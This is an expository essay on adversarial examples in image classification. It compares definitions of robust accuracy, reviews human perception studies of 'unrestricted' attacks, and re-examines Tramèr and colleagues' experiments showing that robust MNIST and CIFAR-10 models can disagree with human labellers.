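People also find such inputs without any generator. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users had posted pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These pictures look natural because they are ordinary photographs with no hidden changes. The app's answers count as errors only because a person can see that the pictures show no hot dog.

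"Unrestricted" has since acquired another meaning. In Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, the term covers altered versions of an existing picture whose alteration no norm limits, such as a recoloured photograph. They leave out images made from scratch, and they complain that earlier papers and competitions had described unrestricted examples only informally. Their own definition assumes that the picture has one correct label, which the model gets right, and then sets three conditions:

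- The label that most people choose is the same for x and x'.
- The model's output for x' differs from that label.
- The average rating of how modified x' looks is within a tolerance Δ of the average for unaltered pictures.

Together with the assumption, the first two conditions are the oracle's criterion for a valid adversarial example, where the oracle is a vote. The third concerns only appearance. If people still call the purple bus a bus and the model calls it a frog, the image meets the first two conditions but fails the third. The definition therefore excludes it, although the model is as wrong as it would be about an invisibly altered bus. The third condition is reasonable for a study of attackers who need to hide, but it has no bearing on whether the model made a mistake.

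### Measuring what people notice

Fazlija and colleagues tested the third condition on a large scale. They ran six published attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs. Each photograph shows a single object, and their target model, which was trained to resist small perturbations, had classified it correctly. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

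They recruited participants online and screened them for colour blindness and understanding of the task. Each participant rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("Definitely Modified") to +2 ("Definitely Real"). Six further pictures were included to catch anyone not paying attention. In all, 346 people completed the task. In the table, success means the attack made the model misclassify the picture, by the researchers' count.

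| Attack | Typical alteration | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unaltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts the colours of the whole picture | 14% | −1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| cAdv | Adds patches of colour | 31% | −1.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours whole regions | 92% | −1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| DiffAttack | Changes edges in the background | 45% | −1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
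| AdvPP | Sharpens edges, distorts the background | 8% | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| ACA | Redraws the picture | 43% | −1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

For an attack to count as imperceptible, the gap in ratings had to be no more than 0.2. This limit was based on how much the ratings of unaltered pictures varied between samples of participants. No attack came close to meeting this limit, though earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible. The most successful attack on the model was also the easiest for people to spot. Automated measures of image quality could not replace the participants' ratings, because taken together they ranked that same attack first.

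The people who gave these ratings had been told to look for editing, and they were wary enough to give even the unaltered photographs an average of 1.0 or less out of 2. Someone looking at the pictures for another reason would presumably notice less. The study measures whether an alert viewer can detect an alteration, which is a harder test for an altered photograph to pass than not arousing suspicion.

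Participants in the rating task also did not have to say what the pictures showed. Under the instructions, they had to mark a greyscale version of a photograph as modified, even though a grey photograph of a bus still shows a bus. So neither a low nor a high rating establishes whether the correct label changed. This is most worrying for ACA, whose results Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the original, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. ACA is one of the more convincing attacks by rating, but if some of its pictures no longer show the object, the model was right to drop the old label, and those pictures don't belong in the 43%.

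Recolouring can raise the same doubt. In the study, Natural Color Fool gave a picture from the ImageNet class "green lizard" a strong, unrealistic red tint. A naturalist might still name the species from its shape, but someone picking a label from a list might not. The only way to find out would be to ask them "What is this?"

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran a similar test with photographs of birds. They showed 330 people 50 images each and asked whether each image was perturbed. The images were ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others altered by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps on the 255-step scale that image files use for brightness. Participants rarely noticed the smallest alterations, but they spotted most of the images altered by 4 steps and over 80% of those altered by 8. They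 had seen examples of perturbed pictures beforehand, and seeing the same bird five times may have helped them, so people who see only one version might do worse.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that alterations of 8 steps may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks, and that small alterations pose the greater risk. That is sensible for a system with a human operator who can intervene, but it is a poor reason to stop counting the errors. An ordinary network in their experiments correctly identified 74% of unaltered birds, 0.15% of those altered by 1 step and none of those altered by 8. If the birds still look like the same species, the failures at 8 steps should count as errors just as those at 1 step do.

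Survey participants were not asked whether the altered birds still look like the same species. An alteration of 8 steps is about 3% of the brightness range, which would hardly make a bird look like another kind of object. But the dataset has 200 species, some of which may differ only in fine markings, and most people recruited online could not name them even in a clean photograph. The right oracle here is someone who knows birds, and it would be easy to add that person's judgements to the detection rates.

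*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study of naturalness, using attacks on traffic-sign classifiers that simulate rust, dirt and fading. The researchers trained an image generator on photographs of damaged and undamaged signs, then searched for the kinds of damage that changed a classifier's output. Thirty-two people rated ten groups of pictures for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. Real signs averaged 4.17 and the artificially worn ones 3.66. Signs altered by two earlier attacks, which simulate a laser beam and a shadow, averaged 2.17 and 1.66.

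The worn signs clearly look more realistic than those with lasers or shadows. The study gives less support to Irshad and colleagues' claim that the worn signs closely match real ones. Their statistical test shows only that the four kinds of picture were not all rated the same, and the half-point gap between worn and real signs on a five-point scale is not obviously negligible. Unlike Fazlija and colleagues, they did not decide in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

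The participants rated how realistic the pictures looked, but the study doesn't report asking them which sign each picture showed. This matters more here than for the birds, because real wear can make a sign unreadable. If rust covers the 5 on a "50" sign, the picture may look natural even though nobody can tell what the limit is. Irshad and colleagues trained their generator to preserve the content of the sign, which should help. But they set the maximum damage so that about 98% of attacks would succeed, rather than by testing when people could no longer read the signs. Their search also treats the model's answer for an initial damaged version as correct, and stops when further damage changes that answer. Averaged over eight classifiers, the attack succeeded on 91% of the images in one dataset and 93% in the other, but these figures are error rates only to the extent that the signs were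 still legible.

### Small changes that are meant to explain

Some searches for a small change that flips a model's output are meant to explain the model's decision, not to show that the model is wrong. The result, a counterfactual explanation, tells someone what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who earns 30,000 a year, and a search finds that the model would have approved an otherwise identical application with an income of 34,000. The two applications are close and f(x') ≠ f(x), as with a photograph and its adversarial version, and the same search program could produce either pair.

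A counterfactual explanation does not depend on whether the oracle's judgement changes. If a competent loan officer would also refuse the original application and approve the altered one, the right answer has changed along with the output, and the explanation describes a model that is working properly. But the search might find that the model approves the loan once the applicant types her street name in capitals. The right decision can't depend on that, so the model is wrong about one of the two applications. If the refusal was correct, the version in capitals is a valid adversarial example. The change to capitals is still a true explanation of how the model decides.

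Some papers require the change in an adversarial example to be invisible, but an invisible change would make an explanation of a loan decision useless. The applicant has to be able to see what changed, and preferably to act on it. Loan officers may also disagree about who should get the loan, which is a problem for a tester who wants to sort pairs of original and altered applications into errors and warranted changes. Such disagreement is rare with stop signs.

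## Three ways to count an error

The result of a robustness test is usually a single number, the robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that no alteration within the budget can turn into an error. To calculate it, a tester has to compare the model's output for an altered input with some other answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three such comparisons in use and named them:

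- Prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x). The new output differs from the model's old output.
- Corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ O(x). The new output differs from the right answer for the starting input.
- Error region: f(x') ≠ O(x'). The new output differs from the right answer for the altered input.

The prediction-change definition doesn't use the oracle at all. The corrupted-instance definition uses only the oracle's label for the starting input, which the dataset already contains. It is named for the idea that the model receives a corrupted copy of an input and should still give the right answer for the original. Only the error-region definition requires the oracle's judgement of the altered input. The error region is the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong, and an attacker succeeds by moving an input into it.

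A valid adversarial example is an error under all three definitions, so they differ only on other cases. Unlike the error-region definition, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count warranted changes in prediction as errors and miss invariance adversarial examples.

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions under which the definitions coincide. If the model is right about every starting input, then f(x) = O(x), and prediction change is the same as corrupted instance. If no alteration within the budget changes the oracle's judgement, then O(x) = O(x'), and corrupted instance is the same as error region. They call the second condition "truth proximity".

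When the conditions hold only roughly, the scores can differ, but only by a limited amount. Prediction change and corrupted instance disagree only about test inputs that the model already gets wrong, so their scores can't differ by more than the model's ordinary error rate. Corrupted instance and error region disagree only about test inputs that can be altered, within the budget, into ones the oracle judges differently, so their scores can't differ by more than the share of such inputs. The error rate is easy to measure, but measuring that share requires an oracle.

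Whether the three definitions are nearly equivalent in practice depends on the task. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that they are, since good classifiers are usually right and small perturbations almost never change the right answer. But *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) adopts the error-region definition because many inputs in the problems it studies lie close to a border between classes.

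### Ten points on a line

A small example shows how the scores can differ. The task is to label numbers "low" or "high". The oracle labels a number "high" if it is 5 or more and "low" otherwise. The test points are 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, and the attacker may move each by up to 1 in either direction.

Even when a model is identical to the oracle, an attacker can change its output from "low" to "high" by moving 4.5 up to 5.5, and from "high" to "low" by moving 5.5 down to 4.5. The points further out can't cross the boundary. 4.5 and 5.5 are therefore failures under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, and the model scores 80%. There are no failures under the error-region definition, because the oracle changes its answer exactly where the model does, so the model scores 100%.

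A second model has its boundary at 6, so it wrongly says "low" for every number from 5 up to 6. Three test points are affected:

| Test point | Attacker's range | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.5 to 5.5 | Passes: the output is "low" throughout | Passes: "low" is right for 4.5 | Fails: "low" is wrong from 5 to 5.5 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 to 6.5 | Fails: the output becomes "high" at 6 | Fails: "low" is wrong before any alteration | Fails: "low" is wrong before any alteration |
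| 6.5 | 5.5 to 7.5 | Fails: the output becomes "low" below 6 | Fails: "low" is wrong for 6.5 | Fails: "low" is wrong at 5.5 |

The next table gives the scores of both models, along with those of a third that answers "high" to everything.

| Model | Accuracy without alterations | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 5, like the oracle | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
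| Boundary at 6 | 90% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Always "high" | 50% | 100% | 50% | 40% |

Neither prediction change nor corrupted instance distinguishes the perfect model from the one with its boundary in the wrong place. Prediction change also gives its best score to the model that ignores its input.

Ordinary accuracy separates the first two models, 100% to 90%, only because one test point happens to fall between their boundaries. If we remove 5.5 and 6.5 from the test set, both models classify all eight remaining points correctly. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, the perfect model still fails at 4.5 and scores 87.5%, while the faulty model now scores 100%. A tester using either definition would therefore choose the faulty model, and ordinary accuracy would not reveal the mistake. Under the error-region definition, the perfect model scores 100% and the faulty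 one scores 87.5%.

The faulty model has the advantage at 4.5 because it doesn't detect that the number has become high. Not everyone who adopts the error-region condition would count that failure. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires the model to be wrong about the altered input, but doesn't count an alteration as adversarial if it changes the true label. By that definition, neither model fails at 4.5. The faulty model is still wrong about 5.2, and a score meant to capture all errors near the test points should include that error.

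The narrower reading is right for counting valid adversarial examples alone. Of the original ten test points, the faulty model has a valid adversarial example only at 6.5, because it was already wrong about 5.5 and the error at 4.5 involves a change in the oracle's judgement. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) introduces separate measures for this purpose. It calls an attack "consistent" if it leaves the true label unchanged, and its narrowest measure includes only new errors caused by consistent attacks. It describes the standard robust error as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability to consistent attacks. On the ten points, that upper bound is 20% for the perfect model, whose real vulnerability is zero.

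### A rule that checks too much

Diochnos and colleagues showed that the same reversal happens with rules a program learns from data. Their inputs are lists of n bits, with every list equally likely. The right answer is "yes" if all the bits in some fixed set, such as bits 1, 5 and 8, are 1, and "no" otherwise. This kind of rule is called a monotone conjunction. They measure the size of an alteration by the number of bits flipped, and a model's robustness by the average number of flips an attacker needs, so higher is better.

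Write |f| for the number of bits that the model's rule checks and |O| for the number that the right rule checks. The paper proves the following:

- By prediction change, robustness is |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|).
- By corrupted instance, it lies between |f|/4 and |f| + 1/2.
- By error region, it is infinite if the two rules are the same. Otherwise it lies between one sixteenth of the smaller of |f| and |O| and that smaller number plus 1.

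In a random list, about half of the bits that the model checks are 0, so the model almost always outputs "no". An attacker who wants a "yes" has to set all those zeros to 1, which takes about |f|/2 flips. A rule that checks more bits is therefore harder to flip, whether or not there is any reason to check them. But if the right rule checks fewer bits than the model does, an attacker who only wants the model to be wrong can use fewer flips by changing the right answer to "yes" while the model still outputs "no".

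The experiments used lists of 100 bits and a standard learning program called FIND-S. FIND-S starts with a rule that checks all 100 bits, and it drops a bit from the rule whenever it sees a "yes" example in which that bit is 0. If the correct rule checks 20 bits, only about one random list in a million is a "yes". The training data then almost never included one, so FIND-S dropped nothing and returned its starting rule.

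Diochnos and colleagues averaged the robustness of the learned rules over 500 runs for each size of target rule, testing each learned rule on 10,000 fresh lists. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, the untouched 100-bit rule needed about 50 flips. Under the error-region definition, it needed about half as many flips as there are bits in the target rule, or about 10 for a 20-bit target.

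Their formulas also give the score of a model that has learned the 20-bit rule perfectly. Its robustness is about 10 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, a fifth of the score of the 100-bit rule, which learned nothing. It is infinite under the error-region definition, because no number of flips can make the model wrong. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the definition. Ordinary accuracy barely distinguishes them, because the 100-bit rule is wrong on only about one random list in a million.

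The error-region definition also has an odd consequence, since a model's robustness can drop from infinite to tiny once it makes a few errors. For any classification task on inputs of n uniformly random bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that if a model is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker can raise this to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits. With 10,000 bits that is 117, just over 1% of them. This happens because, when inputs have so many bits, most inputs are near any set that contains 1% of all inputs. Diochnos and colleagues warn that their results don't cover the distribution of real images.

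### When a perfect model fails

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions under other names. It calls the set of all inputs within the budget of a test input its "ball". It calls the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball", because the model has to give every input in the ball the test input's label. The error-region definition is "exact in the ball", because the model has to give every input in the ball its own correct label.

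Their most extreme example is parity. The right answer depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes it. With a budget of one flip, a perfect model has a robust accuracy of 0% under the constant-in-the-ball definition and 100% under the exact-in-the-ball definition. In general, a model can pass the constant-in-the-ball test everywhere only if the classes remain separate after each is widened by the budget on all sides. As the budget grows, the test eventually requires the same answer for every input.

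Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version because they think an attacker's power should lie in making the model's output differ from the right answer. They describe the constant version as a measure of how sensitive the output is to corruption, which matters more in some tasks. If a smudge turns a handwritten 3 on a cheque into what anyone would read as a 5, the bank still wants to pay out what the customer wrote. The right answer then depends on what the customer intended, so people shown only the smudged cheque are no longer a good oracle for it.

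*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a compromise: a model must keep its output constant around a test input only as far as an ideal predictor would, so a perfect model passes. On the line, the model would have to output "low" for numbers within 0.5 of 4.5, not within 1. According to the paper, however, this loss can't easily be estimated from a sample of data because it depends on the ideal predictor.

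Proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable depend on the definition they use. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2025) use prediction change and require the output to be stable around every possible input, not just around test inputs. They show that no classifier with continuous inputs can meet this requirement unless it gives every input the same output. One of their example models, trained on five points, switches class at about 0.695. However small the budget, an input close enough to that threshold can be pushed across it, which changes the output. This would be true even if the correct answer also changed at exactly 0.695.

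Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues discuss a less obvious case, a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about inputs in a cube with n dimensions, where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. Provided that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, an input from that class is either misclassified or has a prediction-change adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

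1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If there are ten classes, each spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, then U = 10. For ε = 1 the probability is then at least 93%, even for a perfect classifier. In a 784-pixel image, a distance of 1 is about 0.036 per pixel.

But a perfect classifier's output changes only when the right answer does. Every adversarial example that the theorem guarantees for such a classifier is therefore a qualitative change, and the classifier responded to it correctly. In that case, the theorem establishes that nearly all inputs in such a cube are close to a border between classes. Real pictures seem to be different. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured image classes at increasing resolutions and found that each occupies a rapidly shrinking part of the space. U then becomes so large that the theorem guarantees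 nothing.

### The cost of asking about every altered input

A serious drawback of the error-region definition is that it needs the oracle's answer at every altered point, not only at the test points. On the line, a formula gives the answer. For pictures, someone would have to judge every altered version, which is impractical. If we reduce an MNIST digit to pure black and white and let an attacker flip at most two of its 784 pixels, that one digit has 307,720 altered versions. The corrupted-instance definition needs only one label per test image, which is already in the dataset.

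Gourdeau and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage of the version they prefer. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, sets out all three definitions and calls qualitative changes "relevant" and nuisance changes "irrelevant". But Liu works mostly with the corrupted-instance definition, because the true class of an altered input is usually not accessible. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have studied the exact-in-the-ball definition much less than the constant one.

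Diochnos and colleagues separate what a score means from how to estimate it. They use the error-region definition to say what counts as an error, and allow that the other definitions might serve as approximations when the true answer is unavailable. It seems right to treat a corrupted-instance score as such an approximation, provided that the tester has some evidence about how often changes within the budget alter the right answer.

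A tester can also show an oracle only the altered inputs for which an attack succeeded. For the perfect model on the line, this would remove both failures from the count, since the oracle would agree with each new output. For the model with its boundary at 6, it would confirm the failures at 5.5 and 6.5 but miss the one at 4.5, because the attack reports only inputs whose output differs from the starting label. This check needs fewer judgements from the oracle and removes false alarms, but it doesn't find invariance adversarial examples.

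Training data can also leave the right answer for an altered input undetermined. Gourdeau and colleagues imagine two possible rules, one that copies the first bit of the input and one that copies the second. In their data the two bits are always equal, so no amount of it can show which rule is right. But if an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules give different answers, and any model must be wrong under one of them. If the right rule was chosen by a coin toss, the model's expected error under attack is at least one half, even though it may make no errors on unaltered inputs. A similar problem arises with the MNIST digits to which Jacobsen and colleagues added a pixel that indicates the class, because the labels alone can't settle whether the pixel or the shape of the digit determines the class.

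A learner that can choose which inputs to ask the oracle about can do far better. For a monotone conjunction on 100 bits, 100 questions are enough. The learner submits a list of all 1s with a single 0, moving the 0 along by one place each time. Whenever the oracle answers "no", the rule checks the bit that was set to 0. In the experiment where FIND-S learned nothing, these questions would have revealed the rule exactly. But they work only because the rule is known in advance to be a monotone conjunction, and nobody knows what form the rule people use to recognise a 3 takes.

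The questions also concern inputs far from the training data, since a list of 99 ones is nothing like a typical random list. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) studies learners that can ask only about inputs near their training examples. For conjunctions under the uniform distribution, asking for the right answers to individual nearby inputs doesn't raise the budget that a learner can withstand. A stronger oracle does help. It compares the model with the right rule throughout a neighbourhood and returns a counterexample if they differ anywhere. A panel of people could not make that comparison even for the two-pixel alterations of a single digit.

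## Using small distance in place of the oracle

Most testers avoid using the oracle by choosing a norm and a budget ε and assuming that no alteration within the budget changes the right answer. If the assumption is true, the corrupted-instance score equals the error-region score, so leaving out the oracle does not affect the result.

Few papers justify their choice of norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which measured attacks with pixel norms. Half of these used the norms because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason. The study also tested people's perception. No pixel norm fitted the results, and neither did several more elaborate measures of similarity.

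### A distance that agrees with the oracle

Tramèr and colleagues define what a distance would have to do for the shortcut to be safe. A distance d is "aligned" with the oracle if every input that the oracle judges the same as x lies closer to x than every input that it judges differently. In symbols, for all x, x₁ and x₂:

if O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), then d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

An aligned distance would give each starting input its own cut-off, with nuisance changes closer than the cut-off and qualitative changes beyond it.

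Pixel norms are not aligned with the oracle's judgement. The speckled 3 is still a 3, but its L2 distance from the original is 5.6, while the 3 redrawn as a 5 is only 4.5 away. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people hardly notice a slight rotation, although it can be large in norm. Tramèr and colleagues showed a similar mismatch in a photograph. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, but random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

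They write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest alteration that gives x a different class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither O(x) nor ⊥ }

For the 3 in the example, ε* is at most 4.5 in the L2 norm. Suppose it is exactly 4.5. A test with a budget of 4 leaves out the speckled digit, so a model can get a perfect score and still misread it. A test with a budget of 6 includes the speckled digit but also the one redrawn as a 5, and a model has to answer "3" to both to get a perfect score. Any budget large enough to include the speckled digit also includes the 5, so choosing a different budget doesn't solve the problem.

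The smallest distance that changes an input's class also varies between inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019 that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, and warned that setting one budget for a whole dataset may be difficult.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a "fundamental tradeoff". If ε is at most ε*, a model trained to give the same answer within the budget may still be too sensitive beyond it. If ε is greater than ε*, the model learns to ignore a real change. This tradeoff applies only when a developer trains a model for a constant answer within a fixed budget. A model that always matched the oracle would classify the speckled figure as a 3 and the redrawn one as a 5, and would have neither fault. However, the test with a budget of 6 would still count its "5" as an error.

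### An aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing the pixel norms with a distance fully aligned with the oracle is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

Suppose someone has an aligned distance d and one correctly labelled example of each class, which for MNIST means ten images. They can classify a new digit x by finding the nearest of the ten under d and returning its class. If x is a 7, the oracle gives it the same label as the example 7 and a different label from the other nine, so alignment guarantees that the example 7 is nearest. The distance and ten labelled images are therefore enough to classify every digit correctly.

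Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier f can define a distance d(x, x') that is 0 if f(x) = f(x') and 1 otherwise. Inputs with the same judgement are then at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, so d is aligned. Anyone who could build either the distance or the classifier could therefore build the other with almost no further work.

The lemma concerns a distance that is right about all inputs, whereas a tester needs one that is right only near the test images. That is a smaller task, but it still requires deciding whether each altered 3 is still a 3, which the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

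The lemma allows for imperfect distances that do better than pixel norms. One candidate is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the internal features a trained network computes for two images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS distance correlates well with how readily people perceive an alteration. LPIPS is therefore a promising measure of visibility, but visibility doesn't determine whether the picture still shows the same thing.

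### Redrawing digits within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues wrote two programs that alter MNIST digits without using any model, to see how small a qualitative change can be. Both start from a test digit and search the training images of other classes for a close match. They can rotate each candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to six pixels, slant it or resize it before comparing it with the test digit.

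The first program tries to change as few pixels as possible. It finds the pixels that differ substantially between the test digit and its match, and groups them into clusters. Some clusters distinguish the two digits, such as the gap that separates a 3 from an 8, while others only reflect a slightly different pen stroke. The program tries every combination of clusters and uses an image generator to estimate which result looks most like the new digit. This halves the number of changed pixels, to an average of about 26 for successful alterations.

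The second program has an L∞ budget and moves each pixel by at most ε towards its value in the matching digit. At ε = 0.4, it can darken a blank pixel to 0.4 and fade a fully inked one to 0.6. At ε = 0.5, it could turn any image into the same uniform grey. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original.

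| Alteration | Digits whose judgement changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automated, few pixels | 55% |
| Automated, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| Hand-made, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| Hand-made, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

The evaluators were reliable on unaltered digits. They were unanimous on 98 of the 100 images, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two. So the new labels reflect the alterations rather than careless reading.

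The paper's counts for the few-pixel attack don't add up. Out of 100 digits, it reports 55 with an agreed new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement, which makes 107. Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier account of the same study gives 48, 34 and 18, which make 100, though its table also has 55%. Probably, a new label was the most popular answer for 55 digits but reached the 70% threshold for only 48. The researchers used the looser most-popular-answer rule when they chose digits for testing models, which supports this explanation. For the automated attack at ε = 0.3, the earlier account also gives 14 digits at the 70% threshold, where both tables have 21%. If the tables do use the looser rule, the success rates by the stated rule are 48% for the few-pixel attack and 14% for the automated one.

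The difference between 37% and 88% at ε = 0.4 matters more for choosing a budget. Each successful alteration proves that ε* for that digit is at most 0.4, but a failed search doesn't prove that ε* is larger, because a person with an image editor may succeed where the program failed. These tests can therefore show that a budget is too large, but not that it is small enough.

### Robust models on the redrawn digits

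Tramèr and colleagues next gave the successfully altered digits to six classifiers. Two had undergone adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to give each attacked image the label of the starting image. In the table, robust accuracy is the usual corrupted-instance score. Agreement is the share of altered digits to which the model gave the same new label as people did.

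| Model | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels | Agreement with people, few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ up to 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence for digits | 77% | 0% | 63% | 47% |
| ABS, a related defence | 8% | 14% | 43% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 up to 2 | 1% | 5% | 40% | 27% |
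| Defence for sparse changes | 8% | 19% | 45% | 38% |

At ε = 0.3, the two models with high robust accuracy never gave the same label as people. The link between high robust accuracy and disagreement with people is weaker for changes to a few pixels, where the model trained on L∞ attacks has no robust accuracy but still matches people's labels less often than the undefended model. The figures at ε = 0.3 come from only 21 digits, so 33% is seven digits and 5% is one.

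The comparison with the undefended model is less reliable than it looks, because the size of the gap seems to depend on which undefended network one picks. In the 2019 paper, the baseline model agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel alterations, not 80%, while the few-pixel figures for the other models are the same in both papers. The lower figure put the baseline slightly below two of the robust models. It also agreed with people on none of the L∞ alterations.

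A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the network's design fixed and varying only the training budget. As the budget rose from 0 to 0.4, robust accuracy increased and agreement with people on the altered digits fell. A model trained with a budget of 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to alterations of 0.3 and above. So a small budget doesn't prevent the fault, even if no redrawn digits fall within it.

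Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no alteration within the budget can make the model give a label other than the dataset's. Tramèr and colleagues tested one that guarantees this for 87% of MNIST test digits at ε = 0.4. On their 100 automated alterations, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made alterations, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer will not change, and for most of the hand-made digits the unchanged answer is wrong.

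(The paper's introduction gives 60% for the 63%. The larger number fits better with the rest of the paper, because 37 of the 100 automated alterations had changed the label, and a model that kept its answer throughout would be right about the other 63.)

### Why ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the fault

Jacobsen and colleagues use a simple classifier to explain how these models can be so insensitive to a digit's shape and still get 99% of ordinary test digits right. The classifier first rounds every pixel to blank or full ink. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so rounding loses little, and it undoes almost any alteration of less than 0.5. But it also removes grey strokes that people can see. If someone alters a 1 so that people read it as a 4, the rounding can turn it back into the same 1.

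The dataset contains no such digits, so testing on it doesn't reveal the fault. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so features that would be poor at identifying handwritten digits in general can work well on them. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels darker than 0.5. This count should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and alterations of up to 0.4 leave it largely unchanged.

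They also construct an artificial task with this property. One feature is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the right answer. Another is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the right answer about half the time in general but about 95% of the time in a cleaned-up dataset. A model that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of about 95% on that dataset at ε = 0.99, because no change smaller than 1 can reverse that feature's sign. But an attacker can reverse the right answer by changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5, and the model's output will stay the same.

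If developers know that a feature is irrelevant, they can vary it at random in the training data so that the model can't rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the redrawn digits, though those trained with large budgets still agreed less often than the undefended model. High robust accuracy at large budgets also became harder to achieve, as one would expect if that accuracy had depended on misleading features.

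### Colour photographs at the standard budget

A budget of 0.4 is unusually large. Tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow an L∞ change of 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale (8/255, or about 0.03). One could reasonably expect the trouble with digits to disappear at this size.

Earlier evidence of changed judgements came from budgets larger than 8/255, so it doesn't show that 8/255 is unsafe. Tramèr and colleagues report that *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) showed that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. They also cite work in which changes of 32/255 gradually turned CIFAR-10 pictures from one class into another, and an ImageNet case in which 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, though random noise of that size has no such effect.

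In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the standard budget. They had trained a CIFAR-10 model that set a new record of 73.71% for robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks succeeded on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also classify images, labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

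The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the dataset's label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. They called 39% of these "deceptive", because most of the judges made the same "mistake" as the model, and the rest "ambiguous", because no object was clear. The next table restates these results in terms of the oracle's judgement. The numbers in its last two rows are calculated from the 39%.

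| Attacked images that the model "got wrong" | Number | Share of the whole test set | What the criterion implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,902 | 19.0% | The model has made an error |
| Deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% | The model's change was warranted |
| Ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% | The image is unlabelable |

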